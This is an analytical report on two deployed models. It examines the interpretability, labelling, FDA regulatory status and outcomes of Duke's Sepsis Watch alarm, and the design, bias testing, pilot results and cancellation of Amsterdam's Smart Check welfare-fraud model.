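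## A sepsis alarm and the US rule that clinicians must be able to review the basis

Sepsis Watch, a sepsis alarm at Duke University Hospital in North Carolina, went live in November 2018 without explanations for its individual predictions. A one-page label for staff stated that the model "is not interpretable". US law exempts software that advises clinicians from medical-device regulation only if, among other conditions, clinicians can review the basis of its advice.

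### From a risk score to a phone call

In *The Human Body is a Black Box* (2019), Sendak, Futoma and colleagues describe how they built and introduced the sepsis alarm. About one in five patients admitted to Duke develop sepsis, which can make organs fail, and about one in ten of those patients die during their stay.

Front-line doctors proposed the project in 2016, after an earlier alert had failed. That alert was a pop-up in the electronic patient record that appeared more than 100 times a day for some high-risk patients, and staff cancelled 86% of the notifications.

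The new model is a neural network. According to *Integrating a Machine Learning System Into Clinical Workflows*, the team developed it from 42,000 hospital stays and 32 million data points. Every hour, it uses a patient's medical history, vital signs, laboratory results and medication to estimate the chance that the patient will meet the hospital's criteria for sepsis within four hours. Patients whose estimated chance is above 60% appear in red on an iPad app. Patients who already meet the criteria appear in black, based on a separate check that runs every five minutes.

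Emergency doctors don't see the application. A specialist nurse watches it and phones the doctor in charge of each patient it marks red or black. The doctor decides whether to treat for sepsis, and the nurse then tracks any treatment in the application until it is complete. Tracking was a large part of the design because clinicians believed that most failures came from poor follow-up rather than missed diagnoses.

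Someone could check a black entry against the written criteria, but nobody could trace a red one back to its causes. Only 20% of patients above the threshold for a red entry went on to develop sepsis. The review *Exploring the Potentials of Artificial Intelligence in Sepsis Management* reports that the pilot identified an average of 14 patients a day who met the criteria and seven at high risk. If the 20% rate held, one or two of those seven would have developed sepsis.

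### Why the team did not explain the scores

The main reason Sendak and colleagues give is that regulations promote standard treatment for sepsis whatever its cause. Since 2015, the federal agency that runs Medicare has required hospitals to report how often they follow a treatment protocol called SEP-1, which includes taking blood cultures and giving antibiotics within three hours. Once a doctor confirms sepsis, the next steps are much the same whichever laboratory value raised the score.

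This argument is good for treatment but weaker for diagnosis. When four out of five red warnings are wrong, the doctor first has to work out whether a given warning is real. A list of reasons might help, for instance by showing that the score rose mainly because of a fast pulse in a patient who has just had a panic attack.

The team also noted that medicine has no single accepted definition of sepsis and that experts reviewing the same cases often disagree. The Zurich doctors judged their system by clinical plausibility, but doctors agree less about sepsis, which makes it harder to judge a model's explanations that way.

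Finally, Sendak and colleagues compare the model to a blood test. Doctors act on test results without knowing exactly how the laboratory produced them, as long as they know how often the test is wrong. The comparison is fair, but doctors can trust blood tests partly because regulators make sure they are reliable. Machine learning had little such regulation when Duke launched its alarm, so the hospital had to do most of the checking itself.

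### What the hospital relied on instead

The team trained the model on Duke's own patients and compared it with the methods other hospitals used. On past data, it consistently detected more cases early than any of them. Clinicians chose the 60% threshold after several rounds of reviewing patients' charts. For three months before the launch, the system ran silently while four clinical experts who had helped design it tried it out and got a sense of how it behaved. The team presented individual cases at staff meetings, including some the model had got wrong.

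Managers had a governance committee that met monthly and included leaders from emergency medicine, nursing and information technology. It changed the workflow after hearing from the first group of nurses. A separate safety board, which included senior researchers and the chief nursing officer, oversaw the system. The team also registered a clinical trial in advance, set targets for improvement and talked openly about switching the system off if it missed them.

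Duke therefore had something close to an acceptance criterion before the trial began. It was about whether care improved, and did not require evidence that nurses or doctors understood a score.

Before phoning a doctor, the nurses began opening the patient's chart so that they could answer questions. The designers had not planned this, but it supplied much of what an explanation would have provided. Sendak and colleagues conclude that clinical decisions need to be explainable but a model's outputs don't, and that getting from outputs to decisions takes a lot of work.

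The nurse explains the patient's condition, not the model. If the chart shows a fever and low blood pressure, the nurse can say why sepsis is likely but not whether either sign raised the score. As with the intensive-care alerts in Australia, this matters less because the doctor will assess the patient anyway. But an engineer or validator would learn very little from these phone calls, which don't cover patients the model misses.

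The arrangement also required a lot of staff time. The hospital created a full-time job to help staff adopt the system, and the team spent six months on weekly calls with the hospital's IT staff and the supplier of its patient records system. A smaller hospital that only bought the model and printed the label would lack most of what made people trust it at Duke.

Sendak and colleagues assessed their own system, although an independently funded anthropologist studied how people used it. The study drew on 27 interviews and more than 30 hours of observation. Staff may have trusted the model too much early in the pilot, but they adjusted with experience. No patients took part in the design. The team believed that the hospital's ethics review and the ordinary relationship between doctor and patient protected patients' interests.

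### A drug label for a model

The team designed the label, called Model Facts, with clinicians and based it partly on prescription drug labels. It describes what the model predicts, where and when the team developed it, how well it performed and how to use it. According to the label, clinicians should use the score to choose patients for further assessment, not as a diagnosis. They should not use the model in intensive care without further evaluation, because the team had not trained or tested it there, and they should stop using it if staff raise concerns or its performance deteriorates.

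The performance section gives an AUC of 0.882 for patients held out from the training data and 0.943 for emergency visits over six months in 2018. A nurse could easily take 0.943 to mean that 94% of warnings are right. Some invented numbers show how a model can have a high AUC and still be wrong about most of the patients it flags:

| | Develop sepsis | Do not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red warning | 16 | 64 | 80 |
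| No warning | 4 | 916 | 920 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

This model performs well, catching 80% of sepsis cases and raising no alarm for 93% of the other patients. But so few patients develop sepsis that the 64 false alarms outnumber the 16 correct ones, and only 20% of the alarms are right. A nurse deciding how firmly to press a busy doctor needs that 20% figure, which could fit on one line of the label: "About one in five patients shown in red will develop sepsis."

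### Did patients do better?

The Duke Institute for Health Innovation, which developed the system, says the hospital's compliance with the three-hour part of SEP-1 has doubled since launch. The registered trial, summarised in BiotechHunter's *Implementation and Evaluations of Sepsis Watch*, enrolled 32,003 participants between November 2018 and July 2019.

We can't tell from the doubling how much the predictions helped, because the hospital introduced the model, the dashboard and the nurses' new role together. Clinicians had already blamed poor follow-up for most failures, so a nurse who made sure that every patient got antibiotics on time might have achieved much of the improvement without any predictions.

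*Exploring the Potentials of Artificial Intelligence in Sepsis Management* credits the system with improving compliance and cites 62% for timely antibiotics and 90% for blood cultures. Both figures are baselines from before the launch, though they are easy to misread as results.

Better compliance with SEP-1 may not save lives either. A systematic review, covered in CIDRAP's *Study finds no link between CMS sepsis bundle, fewer deaths*, found no evidence that following SEP-1 reduced mortality. In *Complex Sepsis Presentations, SEP-1 Compliance, and Outcomes*, a study of 590 patients, those whose care followed SEP-1 seemed to survive more often, but the difference disappeared once the researchers adjusted for how ill the patients were and how hard they were to diagnose.

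*Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* (2024) compared two emergency departments in another hospital system before and after they introduced a different model. In-hospital deaths from sepsis fell by 1.9 percentage points and compliance rose by 5.0. The researchers believed they were the first to link the live use of a deep-learning model to better outcomes for sepsis patients, which suggests that nobody had yet published such a result for Sepsis Watch. The study had no randomised comparison group, so other changes at the hospitals could have contributed.

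Valan and colleagues have since tested the Duke model on 205,005 visits to four emergency departments at Summa Health, a community health system, according to the same review that reports the pilot figures. This test can show whether the predictions remain accurate elsewhere, but not whether patients benefit from them.

### When clinical software is not a medical device

The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 took some clinical software out of the legal definition of a medical device, and so out of the reach of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). To qualify, software that supports clinical decisions has to meet four criteria:

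1. It does not analyse medical images, signals from laboratory instruments, or patterns from monitoring equipment.
2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's record or clinical guidelines.
3. It supports or provides recommendations to a health care professional.
4. The professional can check those recommendations.

The fourth criterion is the one about interpretability. Under the U.S. Code, the software must be intended for "enabling such health care professional to independently review the basis for such recommendations", so that the professional does not "rely primarily" on them when diagnosing or treating a patient.

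The law allows opaque software, but software that fails any of the criteria is a medical device, and its developer has to satisfy the FDA. The reasoning is similar to the blood-test comparison, in that somebody has to check the recommendation, and if the doctor can't, a regulator should.

The criterion also depends on what the software is intended to enable, so a product could meet it even if doctors never read the information provided. The FDA says some developers may need to run usability tests to find out whether their design works, but it sets no pass mark. EASA's criteria for aircrews don't set one either.

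The FDA's guidance describes what doctors should be able to see. The Duke system provides some of it:

| What the FDA recommends | What Duke's staff had |
|---|---|
| The software's purpose, users and patients, for a use that is not time-critical | A clear statement of purpose, but for an urgent use |
| The input data, and why they are relevant | A label saying that the data come from the patient's record for the current stay |
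| A plain description of how the developers built and tested the algorithm | The origin of the data and two AUC figures |
| Relevant information about this patient, including anything missing or unexpected | Clinical information chosen by clinicians, but no reasons for the score |

The last row would probably be a problem even without the urgency. One of the FDA's examples, software that suggests follow-up after a mammogram, fails the fourth criterion partly because doctors can't find out which variables most influenced the recommendation. According to Duke's label, the sepsis model gives no rationale for high scores.

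### Sepsis alarms in the 2022 and 2026 guidance

The FDA explains the criteria in guidance that is not legally binding. The September 2022 version, *Clinical Decision Support Software*, treats the urgency of a decision as a reason for software to fail the third criterion. Doctors are more likely to over-rely on software when they have no time to consider anything else, so the FDA regarded an urgent alarm as directing them instead of supporting them. It took the same view of any software that gives a patient a risk score for a specific disease.

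The revised version, FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), came out on 6 January 2026. The FDA replaced it on 29 January to delete leftover references to time-critical decisions. These are the main changes for a sepsis alarm:

| | 2022 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Urgent decisions | Fail criteria 3 and 4 | Fail criterion 4 |
| A single risk score or recommendation | Fails criterion 3 | The FDA may choose not to enforce the rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria |
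| An alarm for sepsis or stroke | A device, because it fails criterion 3 | A device, because it fails criterion 3 or 4 |

An alarm that analyses a patient's medical information to detect sepsis is therefore a medical device in both versions. Duke's team stressed that its model was not a diagnostic and that doctors made the final decision. The model would probably still count as a device, because the FDA's example covers any alert that notifies a professional of a life-threatening condition.

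The 2026 version rightly treats urgency as an obstacle to reviewing the alarm's basis. A sepsis alarm does support a doctor's decision, but the doctor has too little time to examine the reasons for it. A better explanation therefore can't remove the alarm from FDA oversight. The alarm would still be a device even if its developer replaced the neural network with a five-line scoring rule that any nurse could follow.

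Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) concludes that the FDA's overall approach to urgent decisions has not changed, and that the agency still hasn't explained when a decision counts as time-critical. In the guidance's examples, the FDA does not intend to enforce the rules for software that estimates a patient's risk of dying within 90 days of a lung transplant, but it does intend to regulate software that predicts a heart attack or similar event in the next 24 hours. Sepsis Watch predicts four hours ahead, so it is well inside the regulated range.

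Four hours is long enough for a nurse to read a chart and phone a doctor, but the FDA is probably right that a busy emergency doctor won't spend that time studying how a model works. The law requires that clinicians be able to review the basis of the recommendation, whereas Duke arranged a second look at the patient. The second look seems more useful for an urgent alarm, but it doesn't show whether the model has started to go wrong.

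Some alarms would fail the criteria for reasons unrelated to explanation. The FDA treats hourly heart-rate and blood-oxygen readings as a pattern, and software that analyses a pattern fails the first criterion. Sepsis Watch uses repeated vital signs, so it might fail that criterion too.

### Alerts that waited for symptoms

A sepsis system at another hospital did show users some reasons for its alerts, but the users hardly looked at them. For *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption*, Henry, Kornfield and colleagues (2022) interviewed 13 doctors and seven nurses at a 285-bed community hospital in the north-eastern United States. All had used the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS) for at least six months.

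The TREWS page listed the measurements in the model and put a star next to the most important ones. The software chose these by replacing each value with the average for all patients and recording how far the predicted risk moved. This display is closer to what the FDA wants doctors to see than anything at Duke. But clinicians had little time to explore it, and none thought that knowing the system's logic in an individual case would change their decision. Some wrongly believed that the system only checked whether values had crossed fixed limits.

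The clinicians had other reasons for trusting the sepsis alarm. They had watched it work on different patients, colleagues had recommended it, and they could ask its developers questions. Above all, they could examine the patient. "[The system] can't help you with what it can't see," said one emergency doctor.

The developers had made this examination easier by delaying the alerts. After feedback from clinicians and the hospital's quality and safety team, they set TREWS to alert only once there was a sign that an organ was failing. Bienefeld and colleagues cited this alarm in the Zurich study, but their claim that clinicians did not trust earlier alerts is a little stronger than the evidence. Henry and colleagues write that the delay "likely contributed" to trust, but every interviewee had used the delayed version, and nobody compared it with an earlier alert.

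The delay can also harm patients, which the study did not measure. If the model could have recognised sepsis in some patients an hour before an organ began to fail, waiting for symptoms that doctors could confirm delayed their treatment by an hour. Clinicians said they might act before symptoms appeared if a clinical trial supported it, or if they had dismissed an alert and later found that the patient had sepsis. Both kinds of evidence concern the model's results and don't require an explanation of its score.

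Across five hospitals and two years, clinicians confirmed sepsis in 38% of the TREWS alerts they evaluated, while 20% of Duke's red warnings proved correct. This difference doesn't show that TREWS is the better model, because it alerted staff only after an organ had shown signs of trouble, when sepsis is easier to recognise. Duke's red warnings were for patients who did not yet meet the criteria.

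Some interviewees worried that colleagues would "stop assessing" and just follow the tool, which is the over-reliance that concerns the FDA. The study can't show how common such over-reliance is, because it recorded only what 20 people at one hospital said about themselves and each other.

### Would a label satisfy both clinicians and AI experts?

One emergency doctor who spoke to Henry and colleagues would want to know which patients' data the developers had used to build and test the system, and whether those patients resembled the doctor's own. A label can provide this information. *Investigating Context in How Clinicians Make Sense of AI* (Mingels, Piehl and colleagues, 2026) looks more widely at what people want to know, reanalysing interviews from 2024 with eight clinicians and eight AI experts in the Netherlands.

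The interviewers showed everyone Model Facts and two other kinds of documentation to start a discussion. The reanalysis does not focus on how people reacted to them, so it tests the label only indirectly, through what each group wanted to know:

| Who | What they emphasised | What Duke's label offers |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | What to do with the output | Partly: assess the patient further |
| Clinicians | How much weight to give it | Little: AUC, but not how often warnings are right |
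| Clinicians | Where it stops being reliable | Yes: intensive care, and long stays with several episodes of sepsis |
| AI experts | Performance figures | Partly: AUC from two tests on past patients, with results from live use still to come |
| AI experts | Hyperparameters, the settings that developers choose for training | No |

The label is more useful to clinicians than to AI experts, as its designers intended. Adding hyperparameters would make it less useful to nurses, and experts can find such details in a technical paper. One expert said clinicians should know a model's shortcomings, but "you do not want to overwhelm them" with information they can't use.

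The gap in the second row is more serious. Another expert said that doctors know the basics of AUC, "but then it stops". The expert thought most doctors assume that the figure applies equally to every patient, when a model may work well for one group and poorly for another. Duke's label gives only overall figures. The FDA recommends telling doctors if the software is untested or performs differently in some groups, so both its guidance and the Dutch interviews support adding this information to the label.

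Some clinicians wanted to know more about how developers had built and validated a model, while others found the information they received too technical. Several learned by experimenting. One would enter an age of 70 for an unusually fit 80-year-old to see how the predicted response to treatment changed. This method has the same weakness as the "what if" display in Zurich. A label could warn against it, though there is little need for such a warning at Duke, where the software takes its data straight from the patient's record.

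Most of the clinicians felt unable to assess an AI system themselves and relied on developers, review boards and regulators to do it. One wanted clear stages of testing, like the trials for new medicines. A label can report the results of such trials but can't replace them. In the first version of Duke's label, the entry for live results was "TBD".

None of the eight clinicians worked in emergency medicine, so they were not the people who would use a sepsis alarm. Another 18 of the 26 invited clinicians declined, so those who agreed may have been unusually interested in AI. A more informative test would give the label to 20 emergency nurses and ask how many of the next ten patients marked red will develop sepsis, and whether nurses may use the model in intensive care. With the original label, most would probably answer the second question correctly but have to guess at the first.

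## Amsterdam's welfare-fraud model: readable to its builders, opposed by those it would judge

Amsterdam's welfare department chose an inherently interpretable model, called Smart Check (*Slimme Check* in Dutch), to give each welfare application a risk score. A high score could lead to an investigation. A council representing welfare recipients still told the city to stop, whereas staff at Duke accepted a sepsis model that nobody could interpret.

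Investigators can ask for bank records, summon applicants to city hall and sometimes visit their homes unannounced. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing, according to figures from Harry Bodaar, a policy adviser to the city, in the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). The article comes from an investigation by Lighthouse Reports, a journalism organisation, with MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw. The city gave the reporters its code and documents, and ran their tests on personal data that privacy law prevented it from sharing.

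Amsterdam had good reason to be careful. The Dutch government had used an algorithm to look for fraud in childcare benefits, and officials wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents. The resulting scandal brought the government down in 2021. When Amsterdam began designing Smart Check in 2019, it wanted to investigate fewer people and find problems in a larger share of cases. Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025) reports that the main aim was to keep people out of debt, because anyone who receives too much welfare has to pay it back. The city expected to spare up to 125 people from debt collection and save €2.4 million a year.

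### Fifteen contributions added together

Smart Check was an explainable boosting machine, a kind of additive model introduced in *InterpretML* (2019). For each feature, the software looked up the applicant's value in that feature's table to find its contribution. It then added the contributions to a baseline and converted the total into a score between 0 and 1.

The model used 15 features, including earlier welfare applications, total assets and the number of addresses on file. According to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, it flagged anyone with a score above 0.56. The contributions below are invented, but they show how someone could read a score:

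| Part of the model | This applicant | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | – | −0.40 |
| Earlier welfare applications | One | +0.30 |
| Total assets | €4,000 | +0.25 |
| Addresses on file | Two | +0.35 |
| The other 12 features | – | −0.10 |
| Total | – | 0.40 |

A total of 0.40 converts to a score of 0.60, so the model flags this applicant. If having one address contributes −0.05 instead of +0.35, the same applicant with one address would total 0 and score 0.50, below the threshold.

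The training software fills in the tables in tiny steps, adjusting one feature at a time and cycling through them all repeatedly. This reduces problems from correlated features. *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (2025) adds that the final tables are averages from several models trained on different parts of the data. The method can also include tables for pairs of features, which are harder to read because each feature's effect then depends on the other.

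A table of points can't show which groups tend to have which feature values. If migrants are twice as likely to have two addresses, they will get the extra points for it twice as often, even though the model doesn't use nationality. The designers left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid features such as postcodes that could stand in for them. They still had to compare the model's results across groups to find out whether this had worked.

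### The questions people wanted answered

*The Fairness Handbook* (City of Amsterdam, 2022) presents transparent and explainable models as a way to reduce harm, because they help people understand how a model works. But many people involved in Smart Check wanted to know something other than how the model worked.

| Who | What they wanted to know or decide | What the lookup tables could tell them |
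|---|---|---|
| Data scientists | What drives a score, and whether the model treats groups equally | What drives a score |
| Caseworkers | Whether a flagged application really needs an investigation | Which data to check first |
| Welfare officials | Whether the model beats the existing process | Nothing without a trial |
| Participation Council | Whether the model would help or harm recipients, and whether the city should use it at all | Which personal data count against an applicant |
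| Elected city councillors | Whether this kind of profiling is justified | Very little |

The caseworkers' row is based on a checklist that the city wrote for them, so it shows what the city thought they needed. *Rechtsbescherming tegen risicoprofilering op basis van de AVG* (Çapkurt, 2025), a legal article on risk profiling, describes the checklist as a flowchart with six questions. One was whether the three most important data points gave a clear sign that the application was unlawful. Others covered the applicant's income, assets and residence status. The checklist was meant to stop caseworkers from looking only for evidence that the model was right.

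The city's data protection officer, the Amsterdam Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte all approved the project. But Sennay Ghebreab, who heads a university AI laboratory that the city says it consulted, warns that a model trained on past investigations can learn the investigators' biases. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, thought the project's problems could not be fixed.

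In autumn 2021, city staff presented the plan to the Participation Council, which had up to 15 members, including welfare recipients and representatives of interest groups. "We wanted to know, is it to my advantage or disadvantage?" said Anke van der Vliet, a longtime member. In March 2022, after two more meetings, the council advised the city to stop.

Openresearch.amsterdam's *Slimme Check* (2024), an account on the city's research platform, calls the council's input valuable. The council had three main objections:

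- Features such as year of birth were discriminatory.
- Processing so much personal data to find a small percentage of irregularities was disproportionate.
- The city was using algorithms on its citizens without transparency or democratic control.

The developers removed year of birth and other features, and took more care to show that they were using personal data responsibly. They could also answer a request for transparency with a readable model and a public description. But the council had also asked for democratic control, and a lookup table can't show who agreed that the city should score applicants. Elected city councillors learned about the pilot only in March 2023, the month it was due to begin. One of them, Elisabeth IJmker, felt that the city was informing councillors instead of asking them to vote.

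The second objection was also about purpose, although it may sound like a request for better data protection. The council wrote that only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. At that rate, about 47 of the 1,582 applications in the later pilot would have been fraudulent, and the model flagged 408. Even if it had caught all 47, almost nine in ten of the people it flagged would not have committed fraud. The city could reply that it was also looking for honest mistakes that would lead to debt. Whether that justifies investigating people who had not committed fraud is a political question, and the two sides could disagree about it while looking at the same figures.

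### The first bias test and the correction

The team trained the model on 3,400 past investigations. In May 2022, it ran the model on applications from the previous year, and experts reinvestigated the ones it flagged, without consequences for the applicants. Lighthouse Reports gives results for the original model, which are shown here per 1,000 applicants:

| | Dutch | Not Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 346 | 530 |
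| Flagged wrongly | 137 | 177 |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 40% | 33% |
| Chance that the model flags someone who needs no investigation | 26% | 44% |

The model looks biased against non-Dutch applicants in every row of the table except the third, where it looks biased against Dutch ones. The city used the second row to define fairness because it wanted to spread wrongful investigations evenly. By that measure, non-Dutch applicants were about 30% worse off. The model was also nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women.

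The team tested its caseworkers in the same way, which few organisations do before introducing a model. The caseworkers had the opposite bias, more often wrongly flagging women and Dutch nationals.

To correct the model, the team changed how much each training case counted. Suppose 60 of 100 non-Western cases and 40 of 100 Western ones had deserved investigation. The team could count each of the 60 as 0.83 of a case and each of the 40 as 1.25, so that both groups contribute 50. Among the cases that had not deserved investigation, it would count each of the 40 non-Western ones as 1.25 and each of the 60 Western ones as 0.83. The two groups would then look equally risky in training.

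The correction worked on the city's chosen measure. Wrong flags became about equally common among Western and non-Western applicants, and in internal tests the model appeared to be 20% more accurate than caseworkers. But the correction widened other gaps. If the city cut wrong flags among non-Dutch applicants from 177 to 137 per 1,000 and kept all the correct ones, 28% of the flags on non-Dutch applicants would be wrong, compared with 40% for Dutch applicants. That gap would grow from about 6 percentage points to 12. Lighthouse Reports also found that full-time parents, whom the model already wrongly flagged more often than other applicants, did worse after the correction. The city had not checked for this.

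De Zwart had predicted this kind of problem in a letter to the city, arguing that a model corrected for migration background could still discriminate against migrant women, or against migrant women in certain postcodes. A data scientist can test a few of these combinations, but the groups soon become too small for a clear result.

### What happened in the pilot

The sources date the pilot differently. Çapkurt, citing the city's final evaluation, puts it between April and August 2023. *Researchworthiness*, the city's public description of the model in the Algorithm Register, gives April to July, and Lighthouse Reports gives June to August.

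The Pulitzer Center article says a person reviewed each application at the same time as the model, but Lighthouse Reports says the model fully replaced the first manual check. The city's flowchart, reproduced by Çapkurt, supports Lighthouse Reports. Caseworkers checked an application only after the model had flagged it. The rest went to the staff who normally handle applications, and they could still ask for an investigation. The city therefore had no independent human verdict on the same applications to compare with the model's.

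The model flagged 408 of the 1,582 applications, or about one in four. Lighthouse Reports found that investigations increased, while the chance that a flagged application deserved investigation barely changed from the old process. It concluded that the threshold for flagging was probably too low. More than half of the training cases had deserved investigation, whereas the manual process had flagged only about 7% of welfare recipients.

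To estimate roughly how much this could matter, suppose half of the training cases but only 7% of real applications deserve investigation. A score of 0.56 means odds of 56 to 44, or about 1.27. Real applicants start from odds of 7 to 93 rather than even odds, so the odds fall to about 0.10. An applicant just above the threshold would then have only a 9% chance of needing an investigation. The city could have raised the threshold, as Lighthouse Reports points out, but the lookup tables alone would not have shown that it needed to.

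The bias had also changed direction. Women were now 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch nationals were more likely to be wrongly flagged than other applicants. Lighthouse Reports could not readily explain the reversal, even though the model was fully readable. One difficulty is that investigators decide whether a flag was wrong, and the city admitted that their verdicts were open to interpretation.

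The city described its bias analysis as inconclusive, which may have been fair. Suppose half of the 408 flags were wrong and half of the applicants were women. A 22% gap would then mean 112 wrongly flagged women and 92 wrongly flagged men. An unbiased model would produce a gap at least that large by chance in roughly 15% of pilots. The city would have needed about 5,500 applications to have a good chance of detecting a real gap of this size.

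### Why the city stopped

In early November 2023, de Zwart formally advised the city to end the project. Later that month, Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman responsible for social affairs, told the city council that he had decided to stop the pilot. The council agreed on 17 April 2024. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* dates the project's final shelving to autumn 2024, but that July, Openresearch.amsterdam had already described it as discontinued.

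Groot Wassink gave bias as the deciding reason. In a letter of January 2024, he said the city could not rule it out "with certainty". He also told councillors that he would have found a pilot with an enormously biased algorithm very hard to justify, and that other parties would rightly have criticised him. After the childcare scandal, even uncertain evidence of discrimination was very damaging politically.

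Performance seems to have mattered less to the decision to stop the model, since the city's own evaluation concluded that it had selected applications more effectively than the manual process and reduced wrong flags. Lighthouse Reports' analysis contradicts this, and the city's claim is hard to verify because there was no parallel human check.

The city continued the project for 20 months after the Participation Council gave its advice in March 2022, so objections to the project's purpose were not enough alone to stop it. They probably made it harder to continue once the pilot had produced doubtful results. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, and others on the team wanted perhaps another 12 months of testing. At the pilot's pace, that would have been about long enough to collect the 5,500 applications, but the city would also have investigated hundreds more people unnecessarily.

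Çapkurt, who is also vice-chair of the Personal Data Commission, criticises the alderman's standard because nobody can rule out bias with certainty. The better questions are how much bias is acceptable and how to keep it low. The city had chosen a fairness measure before the pilot, but no model could meet its stated condition for continuing. It could instead have set a maximum gap in wrong flags between groups, a minimum improvement over caseworkers and the number of applications needed to measure both.

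### Did the readable model help?

People examined Smart Check, found faults and ended the project, but the bias tests did not require an interpretable model. They needed only the model's decisions, the applicants' group membership and the investigators' verdicts, so the city could have run them on a neural network. Outsiders could scrutinise the project because the city was open about its code, documents and results. Çapkurt notes that a legal analysis of the case was possible only because the city had volunteered this information.

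The readable form did help with smaller tasks. Caseworkers could see the three data points that had contributed most to a score, without relying on a separate explanation method that might be wrong. Reporters could invent an applicant and see how the model would score that person. The Participation Council's objection to year of birth led to a change, although the council needed only a list of features to object, and an opaque model also has such a list.

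Applicants may have benefited least from the model's interpretability. The city told them about the algorithm on the application form and let them opt out, but nobody did. That is weak evidence of consent, because someone who needs the money may worry that opting out looks suspicious. Çapkurt could not establish whether the city told flagged applicants why the model had selected them. Under Dutch case law, authorities should be able to explain this, and the reasons would have been easy to get from the model.

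The evidence better supports the other reading, that agreeing on a readable model left the real dispute unaddressed. De Koning doubted that the whole Participation Council would ever have supported the project, and thought there was "too much emotion in that group". His explanation gives too little weight to the council's argument about proportionality, which a clearer score would not have answered. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged* describes research in which a hypothetical right of appeal only slightly increased benefit recipients' trust in AI and did not change their basic rejection of it. Amnesty International's *Automating Suspicion* (2026) says a lack of transparency worsens the harms of risk profiling by leaving people powerless to challenge it, but the profiling would remain even if it were made transparent.

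One of de Zwart's two formal reasons for stopping was that the city had not shown the algorithm to be necessary and useful enough to justify the risk of unequal treatment. A much better pilot would have weakened that argument, but it would not have settled his more basic question of whether a government may use data about past behaviour to judge what its citizens will do.

### Going back to the caseworkers

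When the city stopped Smart Check, it returned to a process that its own analysis had found biased against women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, said this was "a bit like no decision". Jiahao Chen, an ethical-AI consultant, asked why people hold AI to a higher standard than human staff, whose bias nobody had tried to correct systematically. The city promised a report on human bias in the welfare process but had postponed it several times by June 2025.

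This is the defenders' best argument, and van der Vliet accepts part of it. She says the Participation Council had always considered the existing system discriminatory. But the comparison supports replacing caseworkers only if the model does better, and the pilot didn't show that it does. The comparison does support testing caseworkers regularly with the same measure the city used for the model.

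The critics also objected to how the city had spent its time and money. The city estimated the cost at about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte. IJmker recalled discussing with a colleague whether the money could have paid for more staff to contact people in person. Van der Vliet and other advocates wanted the city to deal with the cost of living and the burden on recipients of documenting every change in their circumstances. Henk Kroon, who assists welfare recipients, feared that officials would "hide themselves behind digital walls" and that mistakes would become harder to correct.

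Bodaar has since ruled out using AI to evaluate welfare applicants. De Zwart suggested building an algorithm to find people who are entitled to welfare but have not applied. The city could use the same kind of readable model for this. The people being scored would have much less to fear from a high score, because a wrong flag might lead to an unnecessary letter instead of an investigation, though the council's privacy objection might still apply.
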